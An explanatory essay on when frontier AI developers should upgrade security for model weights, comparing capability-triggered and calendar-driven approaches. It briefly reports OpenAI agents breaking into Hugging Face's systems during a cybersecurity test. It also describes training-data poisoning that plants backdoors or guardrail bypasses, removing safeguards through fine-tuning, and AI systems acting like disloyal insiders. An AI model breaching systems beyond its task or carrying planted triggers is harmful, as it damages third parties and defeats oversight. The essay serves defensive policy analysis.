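# Capability-triggered and calendar-driven security upgrades at frontier AI developers

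## What has to be protected, and against whom

Frontier AI developers, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A rival company could save a great deal of money and work by stealing one of these models, and a government or criminal group could put a stolen model to uses that its developer forbids. An attacker who interferes with training can also leave hidden behaviour in a model that millions of people then use. Defences against the strongest attackers involve special hardware, changes to data centres and stricter working habits for staff, and some of them take years to put in place. Developers and their critics disagree about when that work should start and what should set its deadline.

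### Weights, and what a thief can do with them

A frontier AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model's outputs are good, and the weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights and knows the architecture (the plan for combining them) can run the model.

Most discussions of how to protect weights start from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American research institute with long ties to national security work. The report concentrates on weights because they hold the result of all the expensive work of building a model. Estimates put the cost of training at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost, at the time, less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments a model processes. Someone who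 steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the architecture, but that is harder to keep secret than the weights, and an expert may be able to infer it from the weights' structure.

A stolen copy of a model also lacks most of the developer's controls. Some safeguards, such as filters on questions and answers, account monitoring and the ability to cut off a customer, depend on the developer's servers, so they don't apply when a thief runs the model elsewhere. Others are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. A thief can remove these by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on new examples.

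The evidence for how easily a thief could remove a model's safeguards comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Users of such a model are in the same technical position as a thief. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that safeguards on open-weight models are much easier to remove than those on closed ones. Researchers have also tried to make models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), these methods have tended to obscure the knowledge without removing it, and fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken some of the best of them. Other researchers are trying to embed safeguards so deeply that removing them would take an effort closer to full retraining. If they succeed, a theft will do less harm, but the record of unlearning is a reason not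 to plan on it.

A company can change leaked passwords, but it has no way to delete a copy of its model weights from someone else's machine. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the 2025 International AI Safety Report on this point: once weights are available for public download, nobody can withdraw all the copies. A copy that a thief keeps private is no easier to delete. Better security after a theft therefore protects only later models. RAND, citing press accounts of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024, reported that a leading model had leaked beyond recall at least once, and perhaps twice, by 2024.

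### Theft of methods and sabotage of training

Developers also have to protect the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper to train, which are the subject of a later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Someone who steals a training method needs chips, data and skilled engineers to profit from it, but can then apply it to one generation of models after another, whereas stolen weights provide a single model that works at once. Methods are also harder to guard. A developer can keep weights on a small number of servers, but methods are found in code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can reveal an important one in a short conversation.

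Sabotage damages a model that stays in the developer's possession. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish attacks that make a model perform worse from attacks that turn it to the attacker's purposes, which they call subversion. Ordinary testing tends to reveal poor performance but may miss subversion. In their main example, a coding model writes exploitable bugs only when it recognises that it is working on American software. The usual method is to poison the training data. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted a way around the guardrails of DeepSeek's R1 model by placing malicious text in public code repositories from which the Chinese company drew training data. Banerjee and Aarne also cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers used 250 malicious documents to plant a hidden trigger in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (roughly,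 weights). They take this to suggest that a small number of documents could poison a model of any size, although frontier models are far larger than those in the experiment.

Strict access controls, reliable logs and programmes to detect disloyal staff help against all these attacks, but the attacks happen at different times. Attackers can steal methods before a model exists, poison the model before or during training, and steal its weights as soon as the first copy is saved, which may be months before release. Security that begins on release day is therefore too late to prevent sabotage and much of the theft.

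The tools for measuring protection are also uneven. RAND's 2024 scale covers the theft of weights but not sabotage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built on it to create a parallel scale for methods. Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent framework for sabotage.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND defined its security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker that a system can probably stop. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. The rest came from the security industry, independent AI research and the study of insider threats. The researchers used these interviews and published cases to compile a list of 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights. They range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, bugged equipment and armed break-ins. Some of the tools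 are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

The researchers then divided attackers into five classes and, with the experts, scored how feasible each attack was for each class, on a scale from 1 to 5. In general, a protective measure went into the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly carry out the attack that it blocks. The classes differ in people, time and money, in figures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted in 2026:

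| Level | Attacker that the system should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but real access |
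| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their few top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

For each level, RAND described a benchmark, a list of measures that a system at that level would need at a minimum. Each benchmark includes all the measures from the levels below it.

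SL1 is ordinary good practice, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and logging who opens sensitive files. At SL2 the developer keeps weights only on servers and pays outsiders to test its defences. SL2 does not address threats from insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

Protection against insiders begins at SL3. The developer reduces the number of people who can access the weights, requires more than one person to approve sensitive actions, and lets staff work with the model only through software that makes copying difficult. Because any single defence may fail, the SL3 benchmark also includes two independent layers of security, rising to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

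At SL4, the benchmark moves critical protections into hardware, because state attackers hold stocks of zero-days (software flaws unknown to the software's maker) and a protection that exists only in software may contain one. One example is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the system that holds the weights. Frontier weights run to terabytes, and at an illustrative one megabyte per second, a single terabyte would take more than eleven days to get out, which gives defenders time to notice. The experts argued hotly over such limits, which some called an excellent tool and others called both useless and harmful to legitimate work. Another SL4 measure is confidential computing, in which the processor shields data even while working on it. In mid-2024 RAND judged that technology feasible in the near term but not ready for production. Measures like these can involve changes to how a data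 centre is set up, which a software update cannot make.

SL5 is meant to stop the few operations that the most capable states care about most. Except when a model is serving users, its weights stay on an isolated network, and rules on moving data prevent even authorised staff from carrying large amounts out of the room. Security takes priority over keeping the service running, so engineers may not plug in an outside device to find a fault, even when something critical breaks. RAND says that systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely" stop their attackers, but that one could only "plausibly" claim that an SL5 system stops most of them. In 2024 RAND said that nobody could yet achieve SL5, because some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and that developers would probably need help from the national security community.

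The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. They disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Published evidence will not easily settle this disagreement because, according to many of the national security experts, the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks never become public.

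RAND offered the benchmarks as guidance for security teams, and wrote that they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. They also do not specify which models need which level. A statement that a developer "is at SL3" is therefore someone's judgement rather than a certification, though such statements have become common. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites a December 2026 Financial Times report on security reviews of the two companies, in which the newspaper's sources placed both at or just below level 3. Some developers also have their own tiers, whose numbers do not match RAND's, such as the ASL-3 Security Standard, which Anthropic activated in May 2025 to protect mainly against sophisticated non-state attackers.

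### The scheduling question

Very large AI data centres take longer to build than developers take to release new models. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, tracks their construction through satellite images and permits. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives Epoch AI's range as just over a year to about 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the largest sites at under two years. Anthropic alone introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 in May, Claude Mythos 5 in June and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Even at the fastest pace in Epoch AI's range, a data centre begun in April would still have been under construction in November. A developer that wants a new kind of data centre for a dangerous model may therefore have to order it several models in advance, before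 anyone knows which model will be dangerous.

Four terms help to make the problem exact.

- **Lead time** is the time from the decision to upgrade until the upgrade works.
- **Activation time** is the part of the lead time that remains once the slow preparations are finished.
- **Warning time** runs from a credible sign that a capability threshold is near to the existence of a model that crosses it. A capability threshold is a described level of AI ability at which a developer says stronger safeguards are needed.
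- **The exposure gap** is the time during which a model exists that needs a given security level and does not have it.

The exposure gap starts when the model exists, released or not, because a thief can steal an unreleased model too. If work on the upgrade begins at the first credible sign, the gap equals the lead time minus the warning time, or zero if the warning time is longer. If the slow preparations are complete by then, activation time replaces lead time in this calculation.

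Suppose an upgrade has a lead time of 30 months, including 24 months of slow preparations, and the warning time is four months. A developer that starts from nothing at the first sign has an exposure gap of 26 months, while one that has already finished the preparations has a gap of two months. With a warning time of three years, neither would have a gap. A developer can also close the gap by delaying the model until the security is ready.

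There are three competing views on how to schedule security upgrades. Supporters of capability-triggered upgrades want stronger security to be required when a model reaches, or may have reached, a capability threshold. Supporters of calendar-driven hardening want upgrades to be required on set dates, whatever the models can do by then. Supporters of early preparation with later activation want developers to build the slow parts of a security level now and put the full level into force when a model needs it.

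## The case for raising security when models reach capability thresholds

Supporters of capability-triggered upgrades argue that security should match a model's capabilities, because the harm a thief can do with stolen weights depends on what the model can do. A model that can only draft letters needs less protection than one that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. Since 2023 a dozen AI companies have published safety policies, and most of these policies describe capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards.

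### How an if-then commitment works

Such a rule is usually called an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place or delay the model. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), by Holden Karnofsky, sets out the general argument. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that works on testing AI models.

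The developer first describes a dangerous capability, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, precisely enough to test for it. In Karnofsky's example, a malicious person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise. A model has the tripwire capability if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

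Next, the developer tests its models. The ideal experiment would be to give novices the model and see whether they could build the weapon, but nobody can responsibly run it. Researchers can get closer to it by asking volunteers to carry out the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless substitute, but that is slow and expensive. In 2024 most tests were therefore sets of questions that were easier than the real task. A model that does badly on these questions is unlikely to give good advice on the real task, so the tests can show that a model is well below the tripwire. They can't show that it has crossed the tripwire, because a model that answers questions about a procedure well may still be unable to get a novice through it. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, with the safeguards required once tests show that a model is fairly close to the capability.

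The developer must also say in advance which safeguards the capability requires. In the example, the developer may offer the model only in ways that would reliably prevent a determined user from getting the advice, and may store it only where a terrorist would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.

If a developer's safeguards against misuse by users are not ready, it is enough not to release the model. But an unreleased model can still be stolen, so under Karnofsky's rule, a developer that cannot protect a model with the tripwire capability should not even store one. In practice, the developer would probably have to pause development at the first warning signs, since further training might produce a model that it cannot secure.

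### Anthropic's original design

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and for more than two years it was the main working example of an if-then commitment. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely modelled on the American biosafety levels, which set stricter rules for laboratories that handle more dangerous organisms. Karnofsky quotes the early policy as requiring ASL-3, the third level, for any model that could substantially increase the risk of a deliberately caused catastrophe. Anthropic first tested whether models could help with biological weapons. Under ASL-3 security, non-state attackers had to be unlikely to steal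 the model's weights, and states had to be able to do so only at significant expense. Like RAND's scale, this standard defined security by the attackers it had to withstand, and the security team could choose how to meet it.

Most of the security measures that Anthropic was planning for ASL-3 in October 2024 involve software, permissions and working habits. A company can change these without rebuilding a data centre, so they suit a capability trigger better than the hardware and isolated networks of RAND's top levels. Anthropic's public record of changes to the policy describes the measures (Anthropic, 2026). Employees would get only temporary high-level access to the weights, after giving a reason, confirming the request on a hardware device and getting a colleague's approval. Staff computers would run only approved software. The security team would plant decoys, including fake model weights,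 to expose intruders, and would sweep offices for listening devices. Anthropic wrote that many of the measures were already in place.

The policy became more detailed with use. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split its AI research threshold into one for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher and another for models that could dramatically speed up the scaling of AI. Two months later it excluded sophisticated insiders, and all insiders working for a state, from the scope of the ASL-3 Security Standard. The standard had previously explicitly excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this design in a comprehensive rewrite of the policy.

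### Why supporters want a capability trigger

Strong security slows research and costs money. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that stricter security for the company's research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". With a capability trigger, a developer can put off the expense and delays until it has a dangerous model to protect. Suppose that a security level costs a developer $100 million a year in equipment and slower work. If the first model that needs it is eight years away, a developer that upgrades today will spend $800 million before then. If the model is two years away, it will spend $200 million. Nobody knows when that model will arrive, and a developer that uses a trigger doesn't have to guess. But it saves this money only if it can finish the upgrade in time once the trigger is reached.

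For the same reason, people who expect dangerous models next year and people who think such models will never arrive can accept the same rule. The first group can expect strong safeguards next year, and the second can expect developers to do little more than run some tests. Karnofsky regards this as one of the rule's main attractions, since the two groups would find it hard to agree on a date.

A trigger can also give a security team more power inside the company. Security competes with product launches for engineers and attention, and a launch team can usually argue that an improvement should wait until after the next release. If the company has committed not to release a model without the improvement, the launch team needs it too. Karnofsky expects developers to compete on safeguards when they cannot release powerful models without them. He quotes Anthropic's statement that its security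 team and others "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3.

OpenAI provided a stronger example in August 2026. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached its highest threshold for cyberattack ability. OpenAI began adding stricter controls, including isolated test environments and stronger protection and encryption of the weights, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still waiting. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) confirmed that the model had reached the threshold and said that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release. OpenAI released Astra two days later.

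In this case, OpenAI stopped work on its most advanced model after a finding about capability and waited until better controls were ready, as supporters of this approach say a company should. But the threshold was not the only cause. Shortly before, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI had already started to tighten its research environments in response. OpenAI attributed a two-week pause in some of its training to both the break-in and the capability finding. The upgrade was also a kind that a company can mostly finish in weeks.

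Rivals and lawmakers can copy an if-then rule without first agreeing on a forecast. When Karnofsky wrote in 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published fairly detailed policies, and sixteen companies had announced plans to produce similar ones. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later compared the policies of twelve companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. Governments have since made some of this compulsory. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts models into tiers by capability. It serves as the safety framework required by California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and as OpenAI's public summary under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

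Karnofsky writes that, in the long run, nobody should expect voluntary policies to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and that developers should face stricter rules than they would set for themselves. Karnofsky sees the voluntary policies as prototypes, from which companies and governments learn which tests and safeguards work before anyone writes them into law. Karnofsky also accepts that careful developers may fall behind careless ones, and suggests an escape clause for a developer that finds a less careful rival close to building something more capable. However, weak security also helps careless rivals, because they can catch up by stealing a careful developer's model.

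Critics object that companies may be watching for the wrong dangers. Karnofsky replies that many dangers call for the same safeguards, above all strong security for model weights, so these safeguards would probably also help against dangers nobody has thought of yet. Opponents of capability triggers can use this reply, because if strong security is useful whichever danger arises, there is less reason to wait until a test detects a particular one.

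### What the policies require

The existing policies differ in how much security they require, in when it is due and in what happens if it is missing.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a goal.

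All three High thresholds require the same security controls. OpenAI must have these in place while it develops the model, whereas it needs most safeguards against misuse only before release. The controls include strict limits on access, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, round-the-clock monitoring and independent audits. OpenAI does not say which class of attacker the controls should stop.

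OpenAI had not written a security standard for Critical models when it published the framework, but it promised to halt development until it had specified one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, singled out the response to Critical capabilities as important and still missing. After Astra reached the threshold, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) listed stricter isolation, encryption of the model's saved copies and monitoring of all its activity among the steps taken to secure development. OpenAI may lower its requirements if it can confirm that another developer has released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must then announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would revise the framework, but in September it still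 applied the existing thresholds to Astra.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the first version of its policy, as Karnofsky described it, the company decided case by case which security level a threshold required. It has since tied its misuse thresholds to RAND's scale. According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) requires "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks, which means RAND's SL2 with added measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds at which the company assesses a growing risk and begins to reduce it.

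Google DeepMind (2025) says that it applies security measures before a model reaches a critical level. Under the first version of its policy, if a model reached the company's early-warning threshold before the right safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would either pause deployment or development, or adopt additional procedures such as more precise tests. The second option leaves the company free to continue.

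G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has a simpler rule. The safeguards for a threshold must be in place before a model reaches it, and if they are not, development pauses. A developer that followed this rule and knew exactly where the threshold lay would never have an exposure gap. However, a slow security upgrade could hold up a model until the upgrade is finished.

| Developer | Threshold and required security | When it is due | If it is missing |
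|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, up to version 2.2 (replaced February 2026) | Serious help with mass-casualty weapons: ASL-3 | Before training or deploying such a model | Pause deployment and development as needed |
| OpenAI, version 2 | High: a list of controls, no attacker named. Critical: standard not specified in the framework | During development | High: no release. Critical: halt further development |
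| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Critical levels for misuse: RAND's SL2 plus extra measures | Before the level is reached | Hold development or deployment, or add procedures (first version) |
| G42 | The safeguards set for each threshold | Before the threshold is reached | Pause development |

A trigger's usefulness depends on the safeguard attached to it. In 2025 Sella Nevo, who worked on RAND's security levels, argued in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the companies were promising too little. Nevo pointed out that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for a model that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 does not cover crime syndicates or insiders. Nevo also criticized OpenAI for committing to no concrete security measures, benchmarks or processes, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

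Google DeepMind has since answered much of this criticism. In April 2026 it added measures aimed at insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, the gaps Nevo had identified. Its standard for misuse is still well below SL4, the first level designed to stop leading state-sponsored groups. Theft by a state matters even if the danger in question is terrorism and the likely thief is a terrorist group, because a state can also use a stolen model for other purposes or lose it to someone else.

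The charge against OpenAI was too strong in one respect, since the framework Nevo cited does require specific practices for High models, such as multi-factor authentication and outside audits. But Nevo was right about the benchmark. OpenAI strengthened its controls for Astra, but its framework still doesn't specify what class of attacker the controls must defeat. The security reviews reported in December 2026 placed the company at or just below RAND's level 3, so its actual protection may be better than anything it has promised. Without a stated target, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI is meeting its commitment.

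### Setting the threshold early

Critics say that a capability trigger comes too late for slow upgrades. In the earlier example of a 30-month upgrade, it left an exposure gap of 26 months. Defenders reply that a developer can set the threshold below the dangerous level of capability and start the work when models reach it. If models normally pass this threshold M months before they become dangerous, the exposure gap shrinks by M months, so a margin of 26 months would close the gap in the example.

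OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement is partly an early marker for its Critical threshold, at which AI can fully automate AI research. A model reaches High when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very capable mid-career engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. OpenAI says that the Critical threshold will require large investments in security and other safeguards, and that it must have made significant progress on them by the time a model reaches High. Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels serve a similar purpose for some other risks.

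A developer can also raise security before it is sure that a model has crossed a threshold. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It did so with Astra more than three weeks before it confirmed the result. A developer can start even earlier by using forecasts. Under Karnofsky's scheme, a company that expects a dangerous capability in a certain number of years plans its hiring and security upgrades backwards from that date. Anthropic did some of this for ASL-3. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it decided to put the protections in place for future models although its latest model at the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them.

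These methods make a capability trigger much more defensible than the simple version in which work begins when a model fails a test. But they measure the margin in capability or computing power, while builders and engineers need one measured in months. Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer, with tests that would give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in scale short of the threshold. If a developer's scale grows fourfold each year, a sixfold increase takes about fifteen and a half months. At tenfold growth, it takes just over nine. The same buffer therefore gives less time when progress is faster, and both periods are shorter than the 26 months in the example. Anthropic also reported in October 2024 that its methods could not predict such buffers with confidence.

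A developer can widen the margin, but it then pays for strong security for longer before its models need it, and avoiding that expense was one of the main reasons to use a trigger. For the slowest upgrades, the margin may have to be so wide that today's models are already inside it, in which case a capability trigger and a calendar would both require work to start now. The calendar would be easier to check, because anyone can see whether a date has passed. A capability trigger depends on the developer's judgment of whether its models are near a threshold, and the developer has commercial reasons to decide that they are not.

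## The case for hardening on a fixed schedule, starting now

Supporters of calendar-driven hardening worry mainly about theft by governments, above all China's. They want the work to start now because the defences that might stop a leading state are the slowest to build.

### What should happen, and by when

The best-known statement of this view is *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay that former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do knowledge work at least as well as people, might be three or four years away. Protecting its weights from states would probably take many years, so he wanted a "crash effort" to begin at once.

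Aschenbrenner set an earlier deadline for protecting research methods. He thought that GPT-4's weights would be of little use to China, but that developers were already inventing the techniques AGI would need. He predicted that without better security, key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the prediction came true.

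Aschenbrenner's precedent for early secrecy comes from 1940, years before anyone had built an atomic bomb, when the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish measurements showing that graphite could help sustain a nuclear chain reaction. A German physicist then measured graphite incorrectly and had no published result to check against. The German project turned to heavy water instead, a mistake that Aschenbrenner says doomed it.

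Aschenbrenner wanted developers to begin with what they could do alone. He pointed out that trading firms keep their secrets even though an employee could give away a firm's whole advantage in an hour's conversation. Over the next couple of years, as Chinese espionage grew, developers and the government would move to much stricter measures. Data centres, including those that serve users, would be isolated and guarded like military bases. Researchers would work in rooms built for classified material, and nobody could run code without approval from several people. Aschenbrenner thought only a government could vet staff closely enough, threaten leakers with prison and supply the expertise of its intelligence agencies. He cited a security expert's estimate that if China made stealing AGI weights its first priority, it could probably take them even from a private company that had done everything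 it could to protect them.

Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team who runs the non-profit Palisade Research, had made a similar case that February in a talk published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024). Ladish guessed that most developers were between SL2 and SL3, and argued that they needed SL5 because the top states would probably make them priority targets. RAND's interim report had suggested that some of the necessary research might take five years. Ladish set no date but hoped the work could be done faster, because it needed no fundamental scientific discovery.

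Ladish thought that commercial incentives might get companies to SL3 and a few of them to SL4, but that SL5 would cost so much that any company paying for it would fall behind rivals that did not. Ladish therefore proposed a partnership with government, which has the best attackers to test the defences, can screen staff more thoroughly and can post armed guards. Companies would still play a large part, because they employ most of the best defenders and understand AI systems better. Governments have also failed to protect their own secrets, as when Chinese hackers took 22 million personnel records from the US government. Ladish had no detailed plan for the partnership and worried about giving a government exclusive control of the technology.

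RAND was more cautious in 2024, calling for investments "starting today" if AI systems were to become much more capable within a few years. It generally advised developers to complete one security level before spending heavily on the next, but said that a developer that has to climb several levels within a few years should identify the slow measures in the higher levels and start on them immediately. RAND set no finishing date. It also allowed that the security a model needs might depend on an assessment of that model's risks, so a developer could follow its advice to start early and still use a capability trigger to decide when the full level comes into force.

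The firmest deadline appears in Lisa Thiergart's talk *Security* (2025). Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group working to make SL5 available to American developers. In May 2025 Thiergart said that infrastructure had to be rebuilt in one to two years and that this work was "probably about three years late". If that means the work should have begun three years earlier, it takes four to five years in all, close to the figure Ladish used.

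Thiergart wanted developers, cloud companies and government to share the work, with developers' own security teams implementing most of it. Government could reward progress with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules, and intelligence agencies could test the results. But Thiergart thought the usual government security methods would not suit AI companies. Security clearances take too long, many key researchers are not American citizens, and dividing information as strictly as secret programmes do would slow research too much. There was also no time to move the whole supply chain to the United States, so designers would need other controls to make up for parts and people they could not fully trust.

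| Author | What to do | By when | Who |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Protect methods, then make weights safe from states | Methods: at once. Weights: before AGI, perhaps 2027 or 2028 | Developers first, then developers with government |
| Ladish, February 2024 | Reach SL5 | As soon as possible | Companies and government in partnership |
| RAND, 2024 | Start the slow measures of higher levels early | Start in 2024, no finishing date | Developers, probably with national security help for SL5 |
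| Thiergart, May 2025 | Reach SL5 | Between May 2026 and May 2027 | Developers, cloud companies and government |

None of the four drew up a full schedule of upgrades with a date for each. The two who named a finishing date derived it from a forecast of when AGI would arrive. A calendar can let a developer upgrade without waiting for test results, but its dates can be no more reliable than the forecast used to choose them.

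The first of Thiergart's dates has now passed. In December 2026, the Financial Times's sources placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Almost three years earlier, Ladish had guessed that most developers were between levels 2 and 3. These are informal judgements by different people, but they suggest that the companies have gained less than one level in that time.

### The argument in steps

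The reasoning that these authors share can be put as four premises and a conclusion.

1. Security that can resist a leading state takes years to build.
2. A model that such a state badly wants to steal may exist before that security is ready.
3. Nobody can reverse a theft.
4. Attackers can enter a developer's systems before the model exists and wait for it.
5. A developer therefore cannot wait to see the dangerous capability before it starts work.

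All four premises are empirical, though the second is a forecast. The third is the most certain, because a developer cannot delete a copy that someone else holds.

The evidence in these sources for long lead times is mostly expert judgement. The trade publication SecurityWeek, summarising RAND's work in 2024, gave a lead time of five years for measures such as separate isolated networks for training and research. A year later, in a proposal for the American think tank IFP, Nevo wrote that adequate protection against hostile states was still years away. Aschenbrenner argues that money cannot remove all of this delay, because engineers have to build a secure system, find its faults and build it again. Methods may be no quicker to protect, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found in 2026 that some measures needed against states might also take years to prepare.

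Some parts take less time. According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, a developer could already use proven technology to build a small, tightly restricted data centre for running models. Its limited connections and fixed software make it unsuitable for most commercial use, and RAND recommends it for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects. If the RAND experts who considered SL3 sufficient are right, developers need far less time than Aschenbrenner and Thiergart suppose.

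The claim that attackers can enter early has better evidence. RAND cites a 2017 study that found a median of five years between an attacker's discovery of a zero-day and its detection by an outsider. Chinese hackers obtained and used one American intelligence exploit at least four years before anyone exposed it. Ladish notes that most of the targets listed in leaked US National Security Agency records have never appeared in public reports of attacks.

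These cases show that a state can keep a way into widely used software for years, but not that any state is now inside an AI company or could get from an employee's laptop to the weights. Ladish expected that thefts of weights or important secrets had already happened but did not identify one. If an intruder is already inside, the exposure gap understates the risk of upgrading late. The gap ends when the upgrade is finished, but an intruder who arrived earlier may still have access. The developer would then have to find someone it had failed to notice or rebuild its systems from a clean start.

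The case for starting now assumes that capability may come before the security is ready, and this assumption fails if timelines are long. If the first model a state would badly want is fifteen years away and the security takes five years to build, a developer could wait ten years before starting. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, attacked Aschenbrenner's case on this point, arguing that his forecast of AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed much more scrutiny.

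Long timelines would remove the reason to start now, but they would not by themselves make a capability trigger safe. If a threshold gives four months' warning and the upgrade takes five years, a developer that waits for the threshold will finish the upgrade late whether the threshold arrives in 2027 or 2041. The conclusion therefore also requires that warning time be shorter than lead time. Someone who thinks capabilities grow slowly and visibly can accept the other four premises and still prefer a trigger.

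The forecast also depends less on AGI than it did in 2024, because a capability that states would want has arrived before the security to protect it. Astra reached OpenAI's highest cyberattack threshold in 2026, which makes it an obvious target for an intelligence agency. Three months later, OpenAI's security was reportedly still below the levels meant to stop a state.

Another objection is that China may catch up without stealing anything, and would then have less to gain from spying. Thiergart replies that sabotage would then become more tempting. Once AI systems do much of the research on their successors, progress could become so fast that a developer set back by a few weeks or months might never regain its position. Thiergart also wants strong security to contain the AI systems themselves, which may behave like disloyal employees. Thiergart doubts any design could hold a superhuman system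 indefinitely, but thinks containment could allow time to find something better.

### If the date is wrong

Any date chosen under this much uncertainty is likely to be wrong. If it is too early, developers pay for years of protection that their models do not need. They may also build the wrong defences, since RAND expected its advice on AI-specific defences to change rapidly. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* also warns that state-proof security would greatly slow research on safety as well as capabilities. If the date is too late, a developer can have its model stolen despite meeting every deadline.

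Supporters reply that hardening too late is a much worse error than hardening too early, because the developer may lose control of a dangerous model for good rather than just lose money and time. Aschenbrenner argues similarly that if security slows American research by 10 per cent, the country's lead still grows at 90 per cent of the old pace, but if rivals steal everything, it has no lead. He also expects the government to insist on strict security eventually, and thinks companies will suffer less disruption if they tighten it gradually than all at once.

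His comparison assumes that thieves take everything without the new security and nothing with it. The real choice is between a higher and a lower chance of theft, which a simple calculation can take into account. Let C be the extra cost of starting early and L the loss from a theft. Let p be the chance that the dangerous model arrives before a later start would have produced the security, and r the amount by which early hardening lowers the chance of theft in that case. Starting early is worth the cost if

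p × r × L > C.

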